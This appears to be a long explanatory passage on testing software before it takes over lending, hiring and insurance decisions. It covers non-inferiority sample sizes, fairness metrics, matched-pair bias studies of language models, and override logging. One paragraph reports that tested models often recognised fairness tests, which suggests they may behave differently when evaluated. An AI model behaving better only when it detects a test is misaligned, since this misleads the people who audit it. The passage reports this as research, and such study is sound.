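A non-inferiority test sets a margin in advance and asks whether the evidence rules out a difference that large. Suppose a lender randomly assigns applications to the software or to its officers and counts defaults among the resulting loans. It expects 8% to default in both groups and will accept the software if it is less than 1 point worse. It wants at most a 2.5% chance of passing software that is a full point worse, and an 80% chance of passing software that is exactly as good as the officers. The number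 of loans it needs in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.08 × 0.92 / 0.01² ≈ 11,550

The 1.96 corresponds to the 2.5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance.

With that many loans, the estimated difference has a margin of error of about 0.7 points. If 8.2% of the software's loans default and 8.0% of the officers' do, the true difference could be as much as 0.9 points, and the software passes. If the rates are 8.4% and 8.0%, the difference could be as much as 1.1 points, and the software fails. Failing means only that the lender hasn't ruled out that the software is worse.

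The numbers change quickly with the assumptions:

| Margin | Software's true default rate | Officers' true default rate | Loans needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 8% | 8% | 46,200 |
| 1 point | 8% | 8% | 11,550 |
| 2 points | 8% | 8% | 2,890 |
| 1 point | 7% | 8% | 2,720 |

The last row shows that if a system is actually better, a much smaller test is enough to prove that it isn't worse.

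Even so, many lenders are too small for this. A lender that makes 700 loans a month would need 33 months to make 23,100 loans, and then at least another year to see whether the last of them succeed or fail. By then it would probably have replaced the software.

Testing the software and the officers on the same files takes fewer cases, because files that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference between them. If the software alone is wrong on 3% of files and the officers alone are wrong on another 3%, the test needs about 4,700 files in total. But someone has to establish the right answer for every file. A life insurer can often do this by ordering fuller records. A lender can't do it for applicants it refused, and leaving them out can bias the result.

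A lender that can't run a large enough test can still automate decisions where mistakes do little harm, such as those on very small loans, and leave the rest to loan officers. It shouldn't widen the margin just so that a smaller test is enough.

### Who should set the margin

The margin is the amount of extra harm the organisation is willing to risk in return for cheaper or faster decisions. A statistician can work out how much testing each margin would require, but can't say how much harm is acceptable. The person accountable for losses, such as the head of credit, should set the margin in writing before anyone sees results, after hearing from someone whose job is to represent applicants. The vendor and the team that built the software shouldn't set it, since a wide margin makes their product easier to approve.

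Suppose the lender makes 10,000 loans a year, earning £500 on each repaid loan and losing £4,000 on each default. Each default that replaces a repaid loan therefore costs it £4,500. A margin of 1 point allows up to 100 extra defaults a year, which would cost up to £450,000. If automation saves only £300,000 a year in officers' time, the lender could approve software that loses it money. The maximum loss equals the savings at a margin of two-thirds of a point, which takes about 26,000 loans per group to test. This calculation leaves out the harm to borrowers who default, which is a good reason to choose a smaller margin.

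Small losses can also add up over repeated upgrades if the lender compares each new version only with the previous one. With a 1-point margin and 11,550 loans per group, a version that is 0.3 points worse than the last has about an even chance of passing. If five such versions passed in a row, the software would be 1.5 points worse than the officers, more than the margin allows. The lender can prevent this by comparing every version with a random holdout, a small share of cases that still go through the full human process.

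### Why looking early spoils the test

If managers check a trial's results every month and stop as soon as the software passes, they give it many chances to pass by luck. Software that is exactly 1 point worse has a 2.5% chance of passing if they check only once, at the end, but about a 10% chance of passing at least once if they make ten evenly spaced checks.

The same thing can happen with clean cases. An insurer may restart its count after each error, saying it has fixed the cause, and announce success when it reaches 300 clean cases in a row. If the software is still wrong 2% of the time, the insurer will reach 300 after about 21,000 cases on average, which takes less than three months at 2,000 cases a week. It would then report an error rate "below 1%" when the true rate is 2%. If a fix does work, the insurer has new software and can fairly begin a new test, but it should report the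 earlier failures too.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of cases in advance and wait. A lender that can't wait can use a sequential design, which sets a stricter standard at each look so that the total risk stays at 2.5%. The lender can stop early if the software is doing badly, since that can't lead it to approve bad software. Someone outside the project can watch the results and report to the managers only if there is a problem.

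### Equal error rates, unequal losses

Even errors of the same kind can differ greatly in cost. Suppose a business lender tests two systems on 10,000 decisions each:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors costing £1,000 | 100 | 95 |
| Errors costing £100,000 | 0 | 5 |
| Error rate | 1% | 1% |
| Total loss | £100,000 | £595,000 |

A test of error rates can't distinguish these systems, and a small test of losses probably won't either. A random sample of 300 of System B's decisions has an 86% chance of containing none of the five expensive errors. To show that such errors occur in fewer than 0.05% of decisions, the lender would need to check about 6,000 decisions and find none.

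Limiting the damage is usually easier than proving that it is rare. If all five errors were on loans above £50,000, sending every loan of that size to an officer would reduce System B's losses to £95,000, slightly less than System A's. The lender could also check every large loan during the trial instead of sampling them at the same rate as small ones.

The severity of a mistake also matters to applicants, and it depends partly on whether someone can undo it. An applicant loses little if a wrongful refusal is reversed the next day, but a job applicant who learns six months later that the software misread her résumé has lost the job to someone else.

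### Before review ends altogether

A good record at the exception stage isn't enough to justify the default stage, because that record comes from routine files. At the default stage, the software would also decide the files it has been sending to officers. The lender therefore needs a separate sample of these exceptions, and the 3/*n* rule applies to that sample alone. Ten thousand error-free routine decisions don't set an upper limit on the error rate for files with conflicting documents.

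The lender also needs to know how much its officers improve decisions. The best way to find out is to let the software decide a random share of the exceptions and compare the results with the officers'. A rougher method is to check whether the officers' overrides were right. Suppose they review 1,000 exceptions and change 60 decisions, and later evidence shows that 35 changes were improvements and 25 were mistakes. Review has then prevented a net ten errors. If each review costs £15 and each prevented error saves £2,000 on average, the lender spends £15,000 to save £20,000, so review seems to be worth keeping.

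But the net figure of ten has a margin of error of about 15, so the officers may have done anything from preventing 25 errors to adding five. Review pays for itself if it prevents at least 7.5 errors per 1,000 files. Even if the officers really made no difference, the lender would need about 4,100 exceptions to reduce the margin of error to 7.5 per 1,000. A lender with few exceptions may never have enough evidence to end review, though it would also save little by ending it.

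The last requirement is that the lender has tested a plan for returning decisions to people. Suppose the software decides 1,200 applications a day. An officer who spends 20 minutes on each application can review 24 in an eight-hour day, so replacing the software would take 50 officers. A lender with 20 officers could handle only 40% of the applications. It should run a drill to find out how many its staff can handle, and decide in advance which applicants would wait. US car lenders moved few loans back to people when the pandemic began, possibly because they were short of underwriters.

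If the lender takes ten days to notice a fault, 12,000 decisions that have already taken effect may also need to be reviewed. The drill should include finding the affected files and working out which decisions the lender can still change.

### What supervisors ask for

In April 2026, US supervisors replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk, which is the risk of losses from models that are wrong or misused. Its replacement, the Federal Reserve's *SR 26-2* (2026), says that practices should vary with a bank's size, complexity and use of models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

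According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance covers testing, independent validation, monitoring, and comparing a model's predictions with what happened. But it sets no "enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and supervisors won't criticise a bank for not following it. It therefore has no binding error threshold, and neither the OCC's bulletin nor the Federal Reserve's letter includes a voluntary one. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

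The guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. If the baker's lender were a US bank, the guidance would cover the statistical model that put her chance of default at 6%, but not a language model that read her bank statements. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that bankers will have to work out many of these matters themselves. The agencies plan to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI.

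Singapore's guidelines have broader coverage. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued final guidelines in October 2026 for all financial institutions and all kinds of AI. Firms have until October 2027 to meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems. They have until October 2028 to meet those on controls over an AI system's life cycle, from development to retirement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. MAS plans to consult firms in 2027 about further guidance on AI agents.

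Tan describes the approach as based on principles and proportionate to risk, and mentions no numerical error threshold. Financial firms had lobbied for that kind of flexibility. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association with about 150 member firms in Asia, asked MAS to clarify when a firm is "materially dependent" on AI, but warned against a definition or threshold that would override firms' own assessments. It argued that prescriptive rules could quickly become obsolete.

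Banks in Singapore set their own performance thresholds for AI models. Clifford Chance's *Good practices for AI model risk management* (2025) summarises a 2024 review by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which found that most banks had documented thresholds agreed between a model's developers and its validators, the staff who check it. This is better than choosing a threshold after seeing the results. But neither group is necessarily responsible for loan losses, so their agreement doesn't settle how much harm the bank should accept.

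The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies credit scoring, recruitment software and the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk. Developers must test these systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define beforehand, and must state each system's accuracy in its instructions. The Act doesn't set the thresholds. A bank in any of these places therefore can't get a threshold from its supervisor and must be able to justify the one it chooses.

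### Two proposals for adjusting authority

Two proposals from 2026 give rules for adjusting how much an organisation relies on AI as evidence arrives. In *HAIF*, Bara (2026) proposes levels of autonomy for AI that teams use to write reports, analyse data or produce code. A team moves a type of task up a level when results so far meet measurable criteria, and moves it back down if they stop meeting them. A named person is responsible for everything the AI produces. The scheme borrows from factory quality control, in which inspectors check a sample from each batch.

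In lending, a scheme like this would give software more authority only if its record at the level below was good enough. But loan officers produce that record by catching errors, and Bara warns that people get worse at spotting errors as they do less of the work themselves. Suppose software is always wrong on 5% of files. If officers catch 80% of the errors in the first year and 40% in the second, the recorded error rate falls from 4% to 2%. If the recorded rate had to be below 3%, the software would be given more authority without having improved. A lender could guard against this by planting files with known errors and measuring how many the officers catch.

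Bara illustrates the scheme with an invented product team and leaves testing in real organisations to future work. There is no evidence yet that teams using it make fewer mistakes.

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, replaces the ladder with a sliding scale. The organisation combines the AI's recommendation with one from a reference process that it has already validated:

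final recommendation = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

The weight α runs from 0, where the organisation ignores the AI, to 1, where it follows the AI completely. Suppose the software puts the baker's chance of default at 6%, while an officer who knows about the roadworks puts it at 14%. The lender's cutoff is 11%. If α is 0.5, the combined estimate is 10% and she gets the loan, but if α is 0.25, the estimate rises to 12% and the lender turns her down.

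Dixon sets the weight using Bayesian statistics, which start with an estimate and revise it as results come in. In a much simpler version, a lender might start as if it had already seen 100 cases, 5 of them wrong. After 300 more cases without an error, its estimate of the error rate falls from 5% to 5/400, or 1.25%. If the next 100 cases include 10 errors, the estimate rises to 15/500, or 3%. Dixon's method also accounts for how uncertain the estimate is and how serious a mistake would be, and plans for the fact that nobody can observe the AI's true reliability directly. It relies mainly on the AI's record and gives little weight to how confident the AI claims to be.

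Dixon tested the method on simulated data and past financial markets, against five simpler rules such as a fixed weight and a confidence threshold. The method scored highest when the AI was good, improving or fragile. When the AI was consistently poor, a simpler rule that quickly fell back on the reference process did better. The scoring probably favoured Dixon's method, because it is designed to maximise the measure used to judge all six rules.

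A continuous rule has no final test date, so no one is tempted to stop a trial at a lucky moment. But unlike a properly run non-inferiority test, it doesn't by itself limit the chance of giving bad software too much authority. It also works best when results arrive quickly. Market prices move every day, while a lender waits a year or more to learn whether a batch of loans was good. If the lender's software went wrong in January, the rule might not reduce its weight until the following January.

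## Checking whether errors fall more heavily on one group

Software can make fewer mistakes overall than a lender's officers but more mistakes about one group. In an invented example, officers wrongly reject 10% of the applicants who would have repaid, in every group. The software wrongly rejects 8% of such applicants in a group that makes up 95% of them, and 20% in the group that makes up the other 5%. Its overall error rate is 8.6%, lower than the officers' 10%, but its rate for the smaller group is twice theirs.

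### The adverse impact ratio

Most checks start with selection rates, because an organisation can compare them without data on what happened after its decisions. The adverse impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If an employer shortlists 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 20/30, or 0.67. Under the "four-fifths" guideline used in US employment, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

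A small employer can fall below 0.8 by chance, so investigators also check whether the gap is statistically significant:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. The gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96. If 1,000 men and 100 women apply and their selection rates are 30% and 20%, z is 2.1, so the gap is significant. With only 50 women, z is 1.5 and the gap is not significant, although the ratio of the two rates is still 0.67.

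The result also depends on which decisions the employer adds together. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4 million real applications screened by pymetrics, a company whose software recommended applicants based on how they played online games. Across all jobs, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Opposite imbalances can cancel out in such totals, as they would if software recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses. When the researchers looked at each job separately, 10.6% of the 772 jobs with enough data showed adverse impact on Black applicants, even after a correction for the number of jobs tested. Those jobs received 26% of all applications from Black applicants.

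The games didn't reveal anyone's race, and pymetrics had tried to remove disparities from each model. The researchers don't yet know what caused the gaps, according to Stanford's summary of the study (2026). They estimated that about 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian people would have succeeded if the software had recommended every group at the same rate. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes these as applications from "qualified" candidates. But the study didn't measure who could do the jobs, so the unequal selection it found may or may not mean unequal errors.

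### When equal selection and equal errors conflict

To find unequal errors, an organisation has to compare false rejection rates, the share of good applicants in each group whom it turns down. This is harder than comparing selection rates, because the organisation has to estimate how the people it rejected would have turned out. It may also find that it can't make both selection rates and error rates equal across groups.

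Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and that 800 from group A and 600 from group B would repay. The table compares three hypothetical lending policies.

| | Approved (A, B) | Good borrowers rejected (A, B) | Defaults among approved (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction | 80%, 60% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Perfect prediction, but equal approval rates | 70%, 70% | 12.5%, 0% | 0%, 14.3% |
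| Imperfect prediction, with equal error rates | 76%, 62% | 10%, 10% | 5.3%, 12.9% |

Software that never made a mistake would have an adverse impact ratio of 0.75, below the four-fifths guideline. To equalise approvals, the lender would have to refuse 100 good borrowers from group A and lend to 100 people from group B who would default.

In the last row, the software approves 90% of good borrowers and 20% of bad ones in both groups, so its error rates for good and bad borrowers are the same in each, but an approved borrower from group B is more than twice as likely to default. Group A starts with 4 good applicants for every bad one, and the software is 4.5 times as likely to approve a good applicant as a bad one, so it approves 4 × 4.5 = 18 good borrowers for every bad one. Group B starts with 1.5 good applicants for every bad one, so the software approves 1.5 × 4.5 = 6.75. Better software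 would shrink this difference, but only perfect prediction or equal starting ratios would eliminate it.

It matters why the starting ratios differ. Group B may default more because its members earn less, which is a real difference in risk even if past discrimination caused it. In hiring, the difference may come from how performance is measured. If managers underrate one group's work, an employer that checks its software against their ratings could find equal error rates and still be rejecting good workers from that group.

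### Small groups need large samples

If a group makes up 5% of applicants, a random sample has to be twenty times as large to measure the group's error rate as precisely as the overall rate. Estimating a 5% error rate to within 1 point then takes 36,500 cases instead of 1,825, and supporting a claim of "below 1%" takes 6,000 instead of 300, provided the group's cases contain no errors.

An insurer that can order fuller records for any past decision should therefore draw equal numbers from each group. That reduces the work to 1,825 cases per group, provided the smaller group has that many. If it doesn't, the insurer can combine several years of decisions, or report a wide range and admit that it doesn't know whether errors fall more heavily on one group.

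Small employers have the same problem with selection rates. Bommasani and colleagues followed official guidance and left out jobs with fewer than 30 applicants from the relevant group, but 30 is still very few. If an employer selects 30% of a large comparison group, the significance test will detect a gap only if the employer selects four or fewer of the 30, a ratio of selection rates of about 0.44. About 60% of the pymetrics applicants also had no recorded race, so the researchers think they undercounted the affected jobs.

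### Race-blind mortgage software

US mortgage lending offers a rare chance to compare people's decisions with recommendations from software that can't use an applicant's race or neighbourhood. Most lenders run applications through automated systems from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the Federal Housing Administration, which recommend whether to approve them. An underwriter then makes the decision and can overrule the recommendation.

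Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential records to find out how much of the racial gap in denials came from the underwriters. The 2024 working paper by Bhutta and colleagues covers nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants. (The adverse impact ratio for approvals is 82/92, or 0.89, which would pass the four-fifths guideline even though lenders denied Black applicants more than twice as often.)

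The researchers then compared applicants who were increasingly alike. The table shows how much higher each group's denial rate was than the rate for White applicants, in percentage points.

| Applicants compared | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 3.1 |
| Same automated recommendation | 4.3 | 2 |
| Also similar credit score, debts, income, loan, county and lender | 2 | 1 |

The remaining gap of 1 to 2 points could reflect discrimination or facts that lenders saw and the researchers didn't, such as savings. The automated systems' recommendations helped to separate these explanations because the systems had no data on applicants' race. Among applicants with similar recorded details, the systems were still 1.5 points less likely to recommend approval for Black applicants, so this difference must have come from other details in the file.

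The researchers also measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was with White applicants. The strictest lenders had the largest unexplained gaps for minority applicants, while the most lenient had gaps close to zero. That pattern makes sense if strict lenders apply tough standards to everyone and minority applicants more often fall short on something the researchers couldn't see. Bhutta and colleagues conclude that a gap of 1 to 2 points overstates how differently lenders treated similar applicants. A comparable study of the early 1990s found a gap of about 8 points.

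Some unequal treatment may come before the decision, though. Lenders often attributed the extra denials to incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify, and survey evidence suggests that they gave minority borrowers worse service. A lender that helps one applicant less with the paperwork can then refuse the loan for a reason that looks neutral.

The study is good evidence that removing the underwriters' discretion wouldn't have closed the racial gap. If lenders had followed the software exactly, the denial rates for Black and White applicants would still have differed by about 9 percentage points. But the study doesn't establish that the software's errors were equally common in each group, because nobody knows which of the refused applicants would have repaid. At the time, Fannie Mae's system ignored rent payments, so tenants who had paid on time for ten years but rarely borrowed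 got no benefit from that record. If such tenants were more common among Black applicants who would have repaid than among White applicants who would have, software that never saw race could still have wrongly rejected a larger share of the Black applicants.

### Changing only the applicant's race

A matched test gives software two copies of an applicant's file that differ only in a sign of race or sex. It measures whether the software treats otherwise identical applicants alike, and it requires no information about repayment.

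In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) made six versions of each of 1,000 real mortgage applications, varying the applicant's stated race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 points higher. To have the same chance of approval as a white applicant, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher.

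The researchers then added an instruction to "use no bias" to the prompt, which eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest rate gap.

Results varied widely between models. A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 74% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, while a 2023 version of GPT-4 approved 87% of each group. A small Llama 3 model had no gap because it approved everyone. Claude 3 Opus answered 99.6% of requests about white applicants but only 74.3% of those about Black applicants, a difference that comparing only approval rates would miss.

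These figures show that a model can discriminate even when it has information about the rules against discrimination. They don't predict the gap in a real system, because no sensible lender would state an applicant's race in the prompt.

### What tests of newer models have found

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models about 24,000 pairs of profiles each, identical except for names typical of Black or White Americans. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, chose White-sounding names 2.1 points more often, about the same gap as a field experiment found among real employers. Every later model either had no significant gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3 points. Most of the later models also favoured women.

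Larger gaps can appear when the task looks more like real work. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, told models not to discriminate and found little bias in simple tests. When they added a company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias. The researchers reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points by neutralising the signals for race and sex inside the models, which an employer can do only with access to a model's internal workings.

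An employer that checks only whom its software shortlists could miss a gap in the pay it offers. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries. Every model gave the male version of a résumé a higher estimate, by 1% to 3% on average. Part of that gap came from wording, since the male versions used words like "decisive" and the female versions words like "empathetic". When both versions used the same wording, some models still gave a higher estimate if the name, title and pronouns were male.

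The most reassuring evidence comes from Vohra and Ravikiran, who tested five current models on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a significant gap after correction for multiple tests. Models may behave well in such tests because they recognise them. When candidates were identical except for their names, the models usually described the task as a fairness test. When the researchers hid the comparison among candidates of varying quality, the models rarely described it that way, and there was still no significant gap. The study used only twelve basic profiles for each kind of decision and couldn't rule out small penalties when models ranked loan applicants.

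Mortgage tests of smaller models have produced mixed results. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) found no gap in approvals across 1,500 pairs of files that differed in the applicant's name. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) changed the neighbourhood instead, and three of four models denied more applications from areas with many minority residents. The gap averaged 12 points for one model and reached 20.6 for Hispanic areas of New York. Those gaps are probably larger than a real lender would see, because the prompt stated the area's minority percentage and left out the applicant's credit score.

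In that study, instructions against bias were unreliable. Telling the models to ignore neighbourhood reduced the largest average gap from 12 points to 5.6 but slightly increased another model's gap. The fourth model approved both versions at nearly the same rate but gave different reasons for its refusals. For Hispanic areas of New York, it cited the catch-all reason "other" in 51% of refusals, compared with 8% for the matching White areas. An applicant can't correct or dispute "other", so a lender should compare reasons as well as decisions.

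A model that passes a matched test may fail it after someone changes the model or its prompt. Tripathy and Buckmann found that their models still contained information about race, and that artificially strengthening it reversed nearly all decisions in some conditions. They also had another AI rewrite the prompt until it produced a gap, without explicitly asking for biased decisions. Ordinary applicants can't do this to a lender's system, but the lender might create a similar gap by accident, so it should repeat the test whenever it changes the prompt or retrains the model.

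### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Two models can be equally accurate and still reject different people, as the two versions of a credit model did in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*. Researchers call this model multiplicity. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) points out that some equally accurate models will affect one group more than other models do, so a lender may be able to reduce a disparity without losing accuracy. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a less discriminatory alternative exists in nearly all cases and that firms should make reasonable efforts to find it.

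An invented lender might search like this:

1. Train 200 versions of its model, leaving out different variables or giving them different weights.
2. Discard those that earn much less than the best one.
3. Compare the rest by adverse impact ratio and, as far as possible, by false rejection rate in each group.
4. Test the chosen version on applications that played no part in the search.

The last step matters because the best of 200 results is partly due to luck, especially if the data includes only 100 people from the smaller group. The lender needs to know applicants' race to make the comparison, but the model doesn't use it.

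Suppose the most profitable version earns £330,000 with a ratio of 0.74, and another earns £327,000 with a ratio of 0.83. Using the first would be hard to defend. If the best available ratio were 0.95 but that version earned only £250,000, the lender would face a real trade-off, and the person who sets the error margin should make that choice too. A higher ratio isn't always better for the group, because if the lender reaches it by approving people who will default, those people may end up worse off than if it had refused them.

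Under US law, a firm defending a practice that has unequal effects can still lose if there is a less discriminatory alternative. Federal and state regulators had told firms to look for such alternatives, but Bommasani and colleagues note that a 2025 executive order has made the future of liability for unequal effects uncertain.

### Which standard should decide?

Even people who accept all these measurements can disagree about how fair software has to be before an organisation uses it.

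One view, held by Gao and colleagues, is that a fair model must treat people with the same record alike. They object equally to models that favour Black-sounding names and models that favour White-sounding ones. Matched tests make this standard easy to check. But it relies on the record, which may describe some people badly, as it did for tenants whose rent payments didn't count.

Wrongly refusing a borrower who would have repaid harms her even if the software never saw her race, which is the argument for requiring equal error rates across groups. But if credit records predict repayment less well for one group, equalising false rejections may require a different cutoff for that group. Two people with the same score could then get different decisions, which violates equal treatment and may be illegal.

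Others would compare the software with the people it replaces. If the officers' decisions have an adverse impact ratio of 0.70 and the software's have 0.76, rejecting the software for falling below 0.8 keeps the process that is worse for the disadvantaged group. Having officers review the software's recommendations may not solve the problem, since reviewers can copy biased advice.

But comparison with people is a low standard where those people are prejudiced, and averages don't show how the errors are spread. Among people who applied for ten jobs through pymetrics, 4% were rejected from all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. In the experiment with real employers, Bommasani and colleagues found that rejection by one firm didn't make rejection by the next more likely.

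The most useful minimum standard for handing decisions to software seems to be that it improves on the present process for each group separately. The software should also pass a matched test, and the organisation should still look for a better model. The software in the opening example fails the minimum standard because it wrongly rejects 20% of good borrowers in the smaller group, while officers wrongly reject 10%. The lender couldn't fix this by sending that group's files to officers, because it would then be sorting applicants by race. It would have to find out what misleads the software, such as a short credit history, and send every file with that feature to an officer.

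## First stage: software recommends and a person decides

Software that passes these checks on past files is ready to advise officers on new ones. While officers still decide every case, the lender should find out what they contribute. To do that, it needs to know what officers would have decided without advice, when and why they override the software, and how those decisions turn out.

### Recording judgments before the score appears

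A hypothetical lender receives 1,000 applications a month. Its system hides the software's score on 100 of them, chosen at random, until the loan officer has entered an initial decision and an estimated chance of default. The officer then sees the score and makes the final decision. For the other 900 applications, the officer sees the score from the start.

Suppose the officers' first decisions differ from the software's recommendation on 16 of the 100 files. After seeing the score, they change ten of those decisions to match the recommendation and override the software on the other six, or 6% of the 100 files. On the remaining 900 files, they override it 18 times, or 2%. Because the system picked the 100 files at random, the software should be about equally accurate in both groups. The officers therefore seem to accept some recommendations on the 900 files that they would have questioned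 if they had decided first.

Another possible cause of the gap is that an officer who has typed "refuse" may be reluctant to back down. Either way, the two procedures lead to different decisions, and the lender can wait to see which borrowers repay.

The lender can also use the officers' estimates to test whether their judgment adds anything to the software's score. It takes approved loans that the software gave about the same risk of default, say 6%, and separates those the officers thought safer from those they thought riskier. If 4% of the first group and 8% of the second default, the officers noticed something the score left out. If both groups default at 6%, the officers' judgment added nothing on those loans. The test can't show whether the officers were right about the people they refused.

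*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) applies a test of this kind to logs from Georgia State University, where an algorithm flagged students at risk and advisers chose how to help them. The advisers held 5,269 meetings and recorded their actions from a list of 20, such as telling a student to see an instructor. Among students who looked alike in the university's data, five of these actions were still related to how the students later did. With 20 actions, one or two might pass the test by chance, but the advisers' notes support the result because they mention money troubles and family circumstances that the data left out. Schechtman and colleagues stress that passing is necessary for expertise but doesn't prove it, since an adviser may know who is struggling and still give advice that doesn't help.

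### Logging overrides and judging them

For every override, the log should contain the score, the software version, the officer's decision, the time spent on the file and a reason. A short list of reasons makes them easy to count:

- The officer knows a relevant fact that isn't in the file.
- The file contains a mistake.
- The officer weighs the same facts differently.
- The lender wants the customer for commercial reasons.

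The officer should add a sentence of explanation at the time, because after a default almost anyone can remember having had doubts.

Comparing the results of overrides with those of recommendations the officers followed can mislead. Suppose that over a year officers approve 200 applicants whom the software recommended refusing, and 18 of them (9%) default. Among loans that the software recommended and officers approved, 5% default. The overrides look worse, but they involved riskier applicants who would otherwise have been refused. If the lender earns £500 on a repaid loan and loses £4,000 on a default, the 200 loans earned it £19,000, while refusing those applicants would have earned nothing.

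The software had given these 200 people an average default risk of 18%. If that was accurate, the officers were good at picking out the people less likely to default. The margin of error around the actual default rate of 9% runs from about 5% to 13%, which is well below 18% but includes the lender's break-even rate of 11%, so the profit could be luck.

When an officer refuses someone the software would have approved, there is no repayment record to show whether the officer was right. If officers refuse 300 such people, the lender can approve a random 60 of them anyway. If 15 of the 60 default, the officers have been preventing losses, but if only two or three do, they have probably been turning away good customers. Officers shouldn't know in advance which refusals will be reversed, or they may treat those cases differently.

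### What a low override rate means

Two lenders can have the same override rate for opposite reasons, as in this invented example:

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Files reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 10 | 10 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 0 | 0 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Errors that take effect | 0 | 40 |

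Lender A has good software and attentive officers. Lender B's officers miss four out of five errors, perhaps because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. A manager who sees only the 1% override rate can't tell whether their lender is like A or B. A target for overrides wouldn't help, since officers can meet it by overriding correct recommendations.

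The lender needs to know whether its officers override wrong recommendations more often than correct ones. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies with opposite findings. Sele and Chugunova found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff on a child welfare hotline were less likely to follow a score when the system had displayed it incorrectly, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The lender can learn which pattern its own officers follow by planting errors, which also guards against inflated accuracy records.

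Planted errors can test reviewers only where there is a right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that human reviewers under the European law must also protect fundamental rights, and people disagree about what a fair hiring decision is. Without an agreed answer, it is hard to show that the software has unduly influenced a reviewer. The paper concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now. Recording a reviewer's judgment before the score appears could supply some of the missing evidence, because it shows what that reviewer would have decided alone.

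### Alleged sign-offs without review

Two lawsuits against American health insurers concern the extreme case, in which staff allegedly approve a computer's denials with little or no review.

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged the requests because the treatment didn't match an approved diagnosis. Patients sued in California that July. Cigna replied that the software was a simple sorting tool, not AI, that it sped up payment for routine procedures, and that the reviews took place after treatment. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest proceed.

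The UnitedHealth case, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, is about nH Predict, a program that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that the insurer relied on it to stop paying for older patients' care too early, against their doctors' advice. UnitedHealth replied that the program helps staff plan care and doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let two go ahead, both based on the patients' insurance contracts. Neither of these 2025 rulings decided whether the allegations were true.

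The UnitedHealth plaintiffs also allege that the program is wrong 90% of the time, because about nine in ten appealed denials were reversed. That figure can't be the error rate for all denials, because few patients appeal and those who do probably have stronger cases.

Review times are useful evidence for a lender too, though they can be misread. Nobody can read a bank statement in 1.2 seconds, but an officer may reasonably spend one minute on an easy file and thirty on a hard one. Times that hardly vary between easy and hard files are therefore more suspicious than a low average.

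### Managers who overruled a job test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015, revised 2017) is the best-known study of overrides in hiring. It covers 15 firms hiring for the same kind of simple service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red based on their answers to questions about skills, personality and job situations. Hiring managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked.

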